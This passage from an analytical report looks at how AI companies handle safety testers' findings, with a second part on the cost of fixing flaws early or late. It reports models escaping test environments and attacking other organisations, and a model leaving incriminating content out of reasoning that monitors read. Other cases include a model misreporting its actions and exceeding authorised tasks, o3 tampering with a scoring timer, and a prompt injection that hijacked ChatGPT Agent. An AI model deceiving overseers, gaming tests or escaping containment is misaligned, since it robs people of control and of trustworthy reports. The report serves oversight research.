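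The GPT-4o and o3 stories both concern the time testers had to find problems, and neither identifies a finding that managers rejected. A company that shortens its tests will have fewer disputes about severity and fewer problems on record, whether or not it intended this.

### The sycophantic update

OpenAI published the clearest account of testers being overruled. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch.

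OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

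OpenAI thinks the update became sycophantic partly because the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Its A/B tests also looked at these ratings. A model that had learned to please users could be expected to score well on them. This part of the evidence against the testers was therefore weak, because it reflected the same user preference that probably caused the sycophancy.

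The testers were in a similar position to Roger Boisjoly, whom NASA had asked to quantify his concern about cold O-rings. But OpenAI's account mentions no deadline, and nobody seems to have tried to silence the testers. Their doubts were also vague. A company that stopped every update that somebody found slightly odd might release very little, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble.

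The company promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results are good. A later case provides some evidence of whether it kept that promise.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download and run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed more time for safety tests and to review high-risk areas, and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) He gave no new date. AI News noted that competitors such as Moonshot AI were releasing powerful open models at the time, so the delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update in about a day, but it couldn't have recalled a model that people had downloaded, so it makes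 sense to demand more testing before this kind of release. Altman's post doesn't establish whether testers had found a serious flaw or had simply not finished.

### Emails about poorly monitored tests

The best-documented warning came from two OpenAI employees. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that they had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations.

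The reporters, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, saw internal messages and spoke to staff. Their article also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) and in DT Next, an Indian newspaper. Messages written before an incident are much stronger evidence than memories collected afterwards, because hindsight can't have influenced them. The claim that nothing changed has weaker support, since it depends on the employees' word. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, including about the kind of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, and that managers dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

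The executives' reported reply was about the release date and didn't dispute the risk, which makes it one of the clearest examples of schedule pressure in the published cases. The article says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, but it doesn't identify the executives who answered the emails.

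Outsiders who reported flaws sometimes got a poor reception too. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with help from a model made by its rival Anthropic. They could have read employees' Slack conversations. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

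In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security risks, reported a ChatGPT bug to OpenAI. The bug would expose a user's entire chat history to an attacker who had already compromised the user's device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, said the report stalled in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the bug that month and paid $500.

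An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company took every report seriously and had acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers raised, but recognised "a need to move faster". Wardle's account contradicts the claim of immediate action, although OpenAI fixed the bug quickly once the right people saw his report. OpenAI could reasonably have given the bug a lower grade because an attacker would first need control of the device. That argument doesn't apply to Hacktron's finding, which gave access to the company's own systems.

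The Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses. This financial interest is a reason to read the article's choice of emphasis carefully, but the evidence from the messages and the named researchers doesn't depend on the newspaper's opinion of the company.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it would delay Astra, its next model, because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The company had stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model's attempts earn rewards, for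 two weeks while it strengthened its research systems.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest training run of this kind on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

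OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A review of earlier activity found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed.

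These pauses took time and cost money, which shows that OpenAI doesn't always put the release date first. But both training pauses came after a model had got past its restrictions. OpenAI refused the employees who had warned about monitoring, then made a change within weeks of an attack on another company. It told reporters that its August measures weren't solely a response to the Hugging Face breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the evidence about Astra's abilities supports that. The delay to Astra is therefore the better example of a company acting on a test result before the model had caused any harm.

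OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was more likely than its predecessor to leave incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports this openly. The company argued that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests the model broke security rules less often. Releasing the model may well have been the right decision, but it was also the kind of decision NASA made about its O-rings, and the risk depends on whether OpenAI will accept a further decline in the next model.

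### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in the company's internal tests the model didn't always tell users accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks they had authorised without checking first.

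GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. It was also less likely to give up, a tendency OpenAI calls laziness. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Jain said the company has to balance keeping a model within its limits against the risk of making it too timid to work around an obstacle. The model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe. The flaw was therefore closely tied to something customers wanted, as with the email assistant's ability to read and send mail. Managers would probably find this kind of flaw especially hard to acknowledge, but in this case they accepted the finding.

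In this case, OpenAI did treat deceptive behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it had promised after the sycophantic update. But the part of the promise about weighing a tester's unease against good scores remains untested, because formal tests revealed these problems.

Cancelling the release probably hurt OpenAI's business less than the headlines implied. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the announcement, and a spokesperson said more were coming soon. Customers had plenty of other models to buy, which gave OpenAI something like the fallback plan for GPT-4o. The company was also under intense scrutiny, so another incident would have been unusually damaging, and an executive who cared only about profit might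 have made the same choice.

The decision was still just as useful to the public. The case suggests that researchers are more likely to get a finding accepted when the company has an alternative to sell and expects a mistake to harm it. The main evidence comes from OpenAI and a named official, who had strong reasons to present the decision favourably, but a company rarely gains from telling developers that its new model misleads users.

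### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson blames the optimism of people who have succeeded through great confidence. He says they assume that they can solve problems as they arise, so the company rushes from one launch to the next and never takes enough care. OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argues that this "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear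 power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a disaster. He also calls for new scientific methods to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

The New York Times report suggests a different explanation. Executives worried about a deadline may know they are taking a risk, whereas Robinson's optimists believe they can handle it. His view is closer to Diane Vaughan's account of NASA, and on both accounts replacing a few executives would be a poor remedy.

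OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Robinson wrote his essay after the August and September pauses and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so he evidently thought they were not enough. He is a named witness with long experience, but his accusation concerns a whole culture, which is hard to check. His resignation is also mainly evidence of his own view, since colleagues who thought the pauses had fixed the problem had no reason to write to a magazine. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports other upheaval in the safety division, including Heidecke's departure and the dismissal of three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information.

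### Gates before release

A review just before launch would not have stopped an attack that began during a test. In response, OpenAI has been moving some of its release gates earlier. Its Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, even if the company did not plan to release it. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, the model also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

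OpenAI now wants a safety case for the training process itself. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, acknowledges that the process slows releases. It also describes a central control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

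On paper, this reverses the burden of proof that Robert Lund faced the night before the Challenger launch, because the people who want to continue must show that continuing is safe. One of OpenAI's monitoring rules works the same way at a smaller scale. When software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that they are expected to pause the activity if they can't tell.

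A safety case can still become paperwork that a team writes after managers have decided to go ahead. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework just as its models reach the limits in it. OpenAI says the new rules will be tougher, which a reader could test by comparing the old and new limits for the same ability and asking how many training runs have stopped because their safety case was inadequate.

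### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It withdrew that promise from its safety policy in February 2026, citing the consequences of one developer pausing alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic insisted that its protections were sound enough that it didn't need to slow down.

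Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch it made the decision independently of any security incident. If so, this is a better example of prevention than OpenAI's September pause, which followed a breach. But the only evidence is the company's statement, with no leaked emails or accounts from named employees of the discussion behind it.

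OpenAI similarly complains that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. This resembles the reasoning of P3, the Chinese e-commerce tester whose company aimed to be the second least compliant. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies aren't disadvantaged.

Comparable accounts from inside Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are much harder to find. The New York Times article says that Google and Meta, like Anthropic, have disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. Those disclosures show that the tests were poorly contained, but not that anyone had warned about it. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which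 an outside panel rates companies' safety practices. The grades cover each company's overall practices, so they can't show how its managers respond when a tester brings them bad news.

OpenAI may therefore feature prominently here partly because of who has spoken publicly. It has also disclosed more incidents than any other company. Kokotajlo, who now runs a research nonprofit, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, whose security he called very bad, but that other AI companies were not much better.

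### What staff feared in November 2026

For *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew about the models feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

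The report has many sources for a news story, but it isn't a survey, and people who were content had less reason to talk. The employees were mostly predicting what executives would do, and neither company had released the models in question. So far, their fears are stronger evidence of distrust than of rejected findings.

The distrust could still affect testing. A tester who expects to be overruled may stop reporting smaller problems, as some of the ethics workers did, or may take the findings to a journalist. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The models behind the attack on Hugging Face were still in testing, which supports that point. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use, which would remove the launch date and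 customers' exposure but leave the risks of training and testing.

### Quiet successes and false alarms

Nobody can work out from these stories how often AI companies reject findings. Suppose that testers at several companies report 40 flaws that would each justify a delay, and managers agree to 30 of the delays. Angry employees tell reporters about five of the ten refusals. Only three of the 30 delays become public, because postponing an unannounced release isn't news. Readers hear about five refusals and three delays and conclude that managers usually refuse, when they accepted three quarters of the findings.

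Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had requested two delays. These might never have become public without the trial. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which criticises OpenAI's corporate structure, treats the testimony as limited evidence of oversight.

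Some distortions also favour the companies. They like to announce delays that make them look responsible, and a warning that managers ignored without any bad result goes unreported, just as a quiet delay does. The missing cases could therefore make the companies look either worse or better than they are.

It is unclear whether acting on the employees' emails about monitoring would have prevented the later attack. A warning that came before an incident may have been too general to help, and large companies receive many warnings. OpenAI has supplied some relevant evidence by replaying the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the breach. *Path to Astra* also says that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that suitable protections existed but didn't cover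 the test.

Both results support the employees' position, but neither is conclusive. OpenAI's engineers built the newer system after the attack, when they knew what to look for, and any monitoring they might have added in response to the emails could have been weaker. Testers also sometimes have good reason to switch off a product's safeguards, because otherwise they can't measure what the model itself can do. Someone would also have had to respond to even a good alarm, and the company's executives had told staff months earlier that the tests had to move as quickly as possible.

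## Early and late testing: what project records show

OpenAI's executives were protecting a release date, and how badly a finding threatens such a date depends partly on when testers make it.

### A twelve-week schedule

A hypothetical product is due for release at the end of week 12 and has a flaw that takes three weeks to repair and one week to retest. If testers find the flaw at the end of week 4, the team finishes at the end of week 8 and the product comes out on time. If they find it at the end of week 11, the team finishes at the end of week 15 and the release is three weeks late.

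The developers do the same three weeks of work in both cases. The delay in weeks is the week of discovery plus four, minus 12, or zero if the result is negative. A problem found by the end of week 8 therefore causes no delay, and each week after that adds a week. This assumes that somebody is free to make the repair. A team that is still fixing its last release may have no time to spare even in week 4.

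A flaw that takes an hour to repair and a day to retest doesn't disrupt the schedule if testers find it in week 11. Early testing is most valuable for the parts of a product that would take longest to change. In the email assistant, that is the design choice to let one component both read strangers' mail and send messages.

### When training ends in week 9

An AI model keeps changing while people test it. Suppose training ends at the end of week 9. If testers examine the week-4 checkpoint, the remaining five weeks of training could remove a flaw they found, bring back one the team had fixed, or introduce a new one. The company therefore has to test the finished model too, but a four-week repair must start by the end of week 8 to avoid delaying the release. If the final test takes a week and finds a flaw that needs such a repair, the work can't start until the end of week 10 and the release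 slips by two weeks.

This example uses invented probabilities to show the value of each test. Suppose there is a 40% chance that by week 4 the model has a flaw that takes four weeks to repair, and a separate 10% chance that later training introduces another. Suppose also that the testers find every flaw present and the team can repair two at once.

| When the company tests | Chance of a delay | Average delay | Chance of shipping a flaw |
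|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 only | 0% | None | 10% |
| Finished model only | 46% | 0.92 weeks | 0% |
| Both | 10% | 0.2 weeks | 0% |

Adding the early test to the final one shortens the average delay by 0.72 weeks. If a week's delay costs $500,000, the company should be willing to pay up to $360,000 for the early test. This assumes the test always finds the early flaw, but early tests are rarely that reliable because much of the product is missing. If the week-4 test finds the flaw only half the time, the chance of a delay is 28% and the average delay is 0.56 weeks, so the test is still worth $180,000.

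This is the case for testing in stages. In the first stage, testers look for flaws that would be slow to repair. In the last, they check that the earlier results still hold for the model the company will sell. The company must also leave time to fix any problems found in the last stage, or accept that it may miss the release date.

Majumdar and colleagues would start even sooner. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want red teaming at every one. They think companies that test only what they have already built miss the purpose of red teaming. A red team at the inception stage would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. Someone could have asked in week 1, before any code was written, whether the email assistant needed to send messages. Majumdar and colleagues draw on military and cybersecurity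 practice, and they don't compare projects that tested early with projects that tested late.

### The claim that late repairs cost many times more

In the schedule, a late repair takes the same effort as an early one, which many software engineers would call unrealistic. They believe the effort of the repair itself rises steeply the longer a mistake stays in the product, because other work comes to depend on it. One wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that also need correcting.

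The best-known figures on the cost of fixing mistakes late come from Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large systems built in the 1970s at companies including IBM and Bell Labs. In one widely copied version, a mistake in the requirements costs 1 unit to fix immediately, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Boehm's curve for large projects rises about a hundredfold before delivery, while his curve for small projects is much flatter.

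In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly all later citations back to Boehm's book or his related work. One article listed nine sources as studies of what software errors cost, but only Boehm's contained data from real projects, and four of the others were made-up examples.

The most popular chart, which shows mistakes costing 100 times more to fix late, has an even weaker basis. People usually credit it to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The programmer Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things (2021), reports that the author Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively and found no study behind it. The institute, if it existed, was an internal training programme. TechWell's *Everybody knows that the later you find defects, the more expensive they are to fix* (2013) reports that Bossavit also argued that Boehm had misrepresented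 the few studies he cited, and that one of them found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

The claim that flaws cost far more to fix late in a project could still be true, despite the bad citations. Menzies and colleagues found several later reports of steep increases, including one from five NASA projects whose costs closely matched Boehm's curve. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixing a flaw after delivery of a large project cost more than 100 times as much as fixing it early, but nobody can check those figures because the raw data aren't public. Other reports show almost no increase. At NASA's space centre in Houston, for example, certain non-critical flaws took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours late.

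### What 171 projects recorded

To get better data, Menzies and colleagues used the logs of 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded their working time by the minute, along with the phases in which each flaw was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of flaws it removed. This probably exaggerates the time needed for late repairs, since a long test that finds few flaws assigns many hours to each one.

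| Where the mistake began | First review | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

These are median times. An integration test checks whether separately written parts work together, and a system test checks the whole product. Most late repairs took somewhat longer, but no increase was close to fiftyfold. Even among the slowest tenth of repairs, the largest increase was threefold, from 42 minutes to 126 for requirements mistakes that remained until the system test. The researchers found a statistically significant increase in only one comparison, and it was also threefold.

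The study is much stronger evidence against a fiftyfold increase than against a doubling. Mistakes in requirements took two and a half times as long to fix in integration testing as in the first review, but repair times varied so much that the difference didn't pass the study's strict statistical test.

The projects were also small, and Boehm expected a flatter curve for small projects. The median team had six people and worked for 61 days. The records stop before delivery, so they don't include the cost of repairing a product that customers already use. They also don't separate severe flaws from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the repairs only corrected documentation.

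All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews. Two of the researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that developed it. The teams removed 44% of their flaws before coding began. This constant early checking may explain why late repairs still took little effort. If so, the results would support early testing.

A second dataset shows a modest rise in repair time when mistakes are found later. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones plotted about 7,000 repairs from one safety-critical project and fitted a curve in which repair time grows with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it. On that curve, a mistake found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. Jones adds that finding mistakes early also has a cost, and that people who won't read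 a requirements document may be happy to try out working software.

Wayne also thinks the research tentatively favours the view that late flaws cost more to fix, mainly because a minority are expensive. In one analysis by Dewayne Perry, the flaws that took six days or more to fix typically involved unexpected interactions between features or poor performance of the whole system. Designers could have caught many of these before anyone wrote code. These are the flaws that would delay a release, but they have little effect on a median.

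None of this affects the twelve-week schedule, where a late discovery causes a delay even though the repair takes no extra work. Menzies and colleagues measured working time, but a product manager also worries about delays. Advocates of early testing therefore don't need the hundredfold figure, and a product manager who knows its history has good reason to distrust a tester who quotes it.

### Flaws that need retraining

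AI models may differ from the software in these records because some fixes are possible only at certain points in training. Suppose testers trace a flaw to data used in the first stage, and the only full fix is to restart training. Restarting at the end of week 9 instead of week 4 wastes nine weeks of computing instead of four, which is more than twice as much but far less than 100 times as much.

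Other remedies are about as easy to apply late in a project as early. A filter on incoming mail takes the same few days to build in week 11 as in week 4. Extra safety training comes after the main training, so a team can add another round late if it has time to test the new checkpoint.

The choice of remedy could also mislead anyone who reads the records. A team that finds a data problem in week 11 is unlikely to restart nine weeks of training, and will probably install a filter instead. The log then shows a late flaw that took three days to fix, so late repairs look quick because the team avoided retraining. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own data, since a quick repair may be less robust. To keep useful records, an AI company would have to note which remedies the team rejected and whether the flaw came back.

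### Repeated rounds on Phi-3

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) gives an unusually full account of how Microsoft tested and retrained Phi-3, a family of language models it released in April 2024, in repeated rounds. In each round, the training team assembled examples of safe answers, trained the model on them and scored several versions on standard tests. It then sent the most promising version to Microsoft's AI red team, which worked independently. The red team's findings determined what went into the next set of training examples.

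The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. The less skilled kind asked outright for harmful content, in a single message or over several turns. The more skilled kind disguised requests in simple codes, used tricks already circulating online, or began with innocent questions and gradually escalated. Software generated and scored most of the attacks, and people checked the scores.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to the red team's prompts. This is Microsoft's figure for its own product, and it probably overstates the protection against new attacks, because the company wrote training examples to counter the problems the red team reported and then measured the improvement with prompts from the same team. A later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted well-known tricks but still produced hate speech and fake news when testers drew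 it into role-play over several turns.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful prompts but also 26.4% of harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused fewer of both (79% and 12.4%). *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* doesn't compare these scores before and after the cycle, so the safety work may not have caused all the unnecessary refusals.

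Microsoft concluded that repeated rounds of red teaming and retraining removed many more risks from its Phi-3 models than a single round of training usually can. That is plausible, because each round gives the red team a chance to catch weak repairs. But the published comparison is between models that went through several rounds and models that went through none, so it can't show how much the second and third rounds added. Microsoft also didn't report how long the rounds took or whether they delayed the release. The Phi-3 models were small and fairly cheap to retrain, and a company with a much larger model might not be able to afford as many rounds.

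Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated cycles of testing and repair, as was done with Phi-3, because no one can guarantee that an AI system is secure. The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Because a repair can create new risks, they suggest that attackers and defenders work together continuously, a practice known as purple teaming.

### Security scans in a team's routine

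A company can also make security testing part of ordinary work rather than a special event before release. Thool and Brown (2024), in *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD*, studied a 23-person team that tried this. The team ran login and identity services for a large organisation and had previously checked security by hand, with no regular schedule. It adopted dynamic application security testing (DAST), in which software attacks a running web application from outside and reports the weaknesses it finds. Thool worked in the team for three months and led the project.

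The first scanning tool couldn't handle the team's more complex web pages, so the team bought another. The original plan was to scan automatically as part of building and releasing new code, but the team agreed instead to scan every three months. It also agreed to deal only with alerts of medium or high severity, because nobody had time for the rest. A flaw introduced the day after a scan could stay in the product for nearly three months before the next scan.

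All ten members interviewed afterwards were willing to continue, and eight said the scans had little or no effect on the team's speed. But one engineer had done almost all the work, and a manager spent 10 to 15 minutes on the results every three months. A lead developer said the scans had found nothing that needed fixing, although two colleagues said the scans had revealed weaknesses.

The interviews show that people accept a test that requires no work from them, but not that routine testing reduces resistance, because hardly anyone had to spend time on a repair. The interviewees may also have been polite, since at least one was speaking to the engineer who had set up the scans. One developer's long-term goal was for any vulnerability to block a release automatically. That would really test the team's goodwill, because a finding could then make it miss a release date.

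### Outside testers' access and time

Outside testers usually arrive later than a company's own staff and have less time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, tested earlier checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, according to the safety report published with the models (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also gave METR some internal test results and helped it interpret the results of its own tests. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of attempts at METR's tasks. In one task, which involved making a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer.

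METR found something important in a short time, which fits the view of the OpenAI staff who thought brief testing was enough. But METR also warned that outsiders can give only limited assurance about a model's safety if they test it only after training. It recommended tests during development, and tests for models that hide their abilities. METR had even less time with GPT-4.5, receiving an earlier checkpoint a week before release.

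An evaluation published after a model's launch can't delay that launch. METR's *Evaluation reports* page dates its GPT-4o report to August 2024, about three months after OpenAI released the model. METR published its o3 report on the day o3 was released.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise evaluators adequate time to design, run and analyse their tests, and the code treats at least 20 working days as a sign of adequate time for most risks and methods. METR's 15 days with o3 would have fallen short. In the twelve-week schedule, evaluators who started when training ended in week 9 would finish at the end of week 13, after the planned release, even if they found nothing. If they reported a flaw on their last day that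 took four weeks to fix, the release would be five weeks late. A company can avoid missing its release date by letting evaluators prepare their tests on earlier checkpoints, or by setting a later date.

Government testers also had early access to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Before release, the US AI Safety Institute tested the models for cyber and biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute tested for these and other risks, along with an early version of the safeguards. Later in 2025 the US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with a prompt injection and took control of the agent's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within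 one business day.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. It reported that one of their attacks led it to redesign the filters' structure rather than just block that attack. Advocates of early testing would predict this, since a prototype is easier to redesign. But the accounts come from the companies, which had reason to publicise collaborations that went well.

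### How many AI flaws companies fix

Most data on how often AI flaws are fixed comes from companies that sell security testing. One of them, Cobalt, reported in 2025 that its customers had fixed about 21% of the flaws its testers found in generative AI applications, compared with 48% of flaws in all the products it tested. The gap is consistent with AI flaws being harder to fix. But Cobalt's customers aren't a random sample, and a vendor benefits when its figures alarm potential buyers.

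A repair rate also depends on when the flaws are counted. If testers reported half the AI flaws in the month before the count, many repairs may be unfinished. An open flaw may also be less dangerous than it looks if, for example, the customer has cut off the AI assistant's access to email.

Microsoft's 75% figure for Phi-3 isn't comparable to Cobalt's, because it measures how much less often the models gave harmful answers, whereas Cobalt counts closed findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe more than 80 red-team operations but don't report how many findings the product teams fixed. A company with a central red team should have that count, and it would be more informative than the number of products tested.

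### Drawbacks of early testing

An early test can give false reassurance because a model gains abilities as it develops. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to read instructions in base64, a simple way of encoding text, and is therefore safe from attacks hidden in it. A larger model may decode and follow the instructions. The same change could happen during training, so an attack that fails in week 4 could succeed in week 9. Further training can also remove a flaw, so a team may spend three weeks repairing one that would have disappeared anyway.

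Staged testing also repeats work. Software can easily rerun old attacks on each new checkpoint, but people still have to invent new ones and judge ambiguous answers. On Phi-3, they also carried out the gradually escalating conversations by hand. A red team that spends its year retesting one model has less time for the company's other products.

Early testers may also lose some independence. Some of the Chinese red teamers said that testers who work beside developers for months can become less inventive. They may also not want to embarrass colleagues. Microsoft kept its red team separate from the people who trained Phi-3. The problem for outside testers is instead that they depend on the company for access and often for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on their results. Some decline payment, and METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations.

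Early findings are the easiest to act on, but OpenAI's standard contract terms also make them the easiest to conceal. The terms treat anything a tester discovers through an unreleased model as confidential, including findings about individual snapshots. A tester who finds a flaw in the released product can show it to the public with an ordinary account. If the company ignores a flaw in an early snapshot or repairs it badly, outsiders may never learn that anyone had warned about it.

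OpenAI has shown one way to limit this problem. Before it released gpt-oss, its downloadable model, it asked outside experts to review how it was estimating the worst harm someone could cause by retraining the model. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could judge those decisions.

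### Cheaper repairs and less resistance

Supporters of early testing often claim that it lowers the cost of repairs and makes managers more willing to accept findings. The first claim has moderate support. In most projects, delay seems to add only modestly to the work of repairing ordinary software, though some design flaws are much more expensive, and restarting an AI model's training certainly costs more near the end. Finding problems early also avoids delaying the release.

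Menzies and colleagues' results can't show whether the second claim, that early findings get a better reception, is true. The project logs record only flaws that somebody fixed, and contain no disputed severity ratings or tests that a manager stopped. The claim is still plausible, because a manager has less reason to fight a finding that doesn't threaten the launch.

The more detailed cases give mixed evidence on whether early testing helps. Some ethics workers had more influence when they joined a product early, but the teams that invited them may have been unusually receptive. NASA's engineers objected to the joint that later failed on Challenger years before the first shuttle flight, but their managers didn't change the design. The ChatGPT Agent flaw was found after the product launched, and OpenAI fixed it in a day. A working attack had shown how severe the flaw was. Clear proof of severity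 and a quick fix may matter more than when a flaw is found.

When testers find a flaw early, managers also have a defensible reason to postpone the repair. In the twelve-week schedule, a team that learns of the flaw in week 4 can postpone the repair by four weeks without affecting the release, and most teams have more urgent work in those weeks. If nobody schedules the repair, the flaw may still be there in week 11. Fixing it then will delay the launch by three weeks, so the manager has the same reason to resist as if the testers had just found it.

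## Experiments and company trials on changing developers' behaviour

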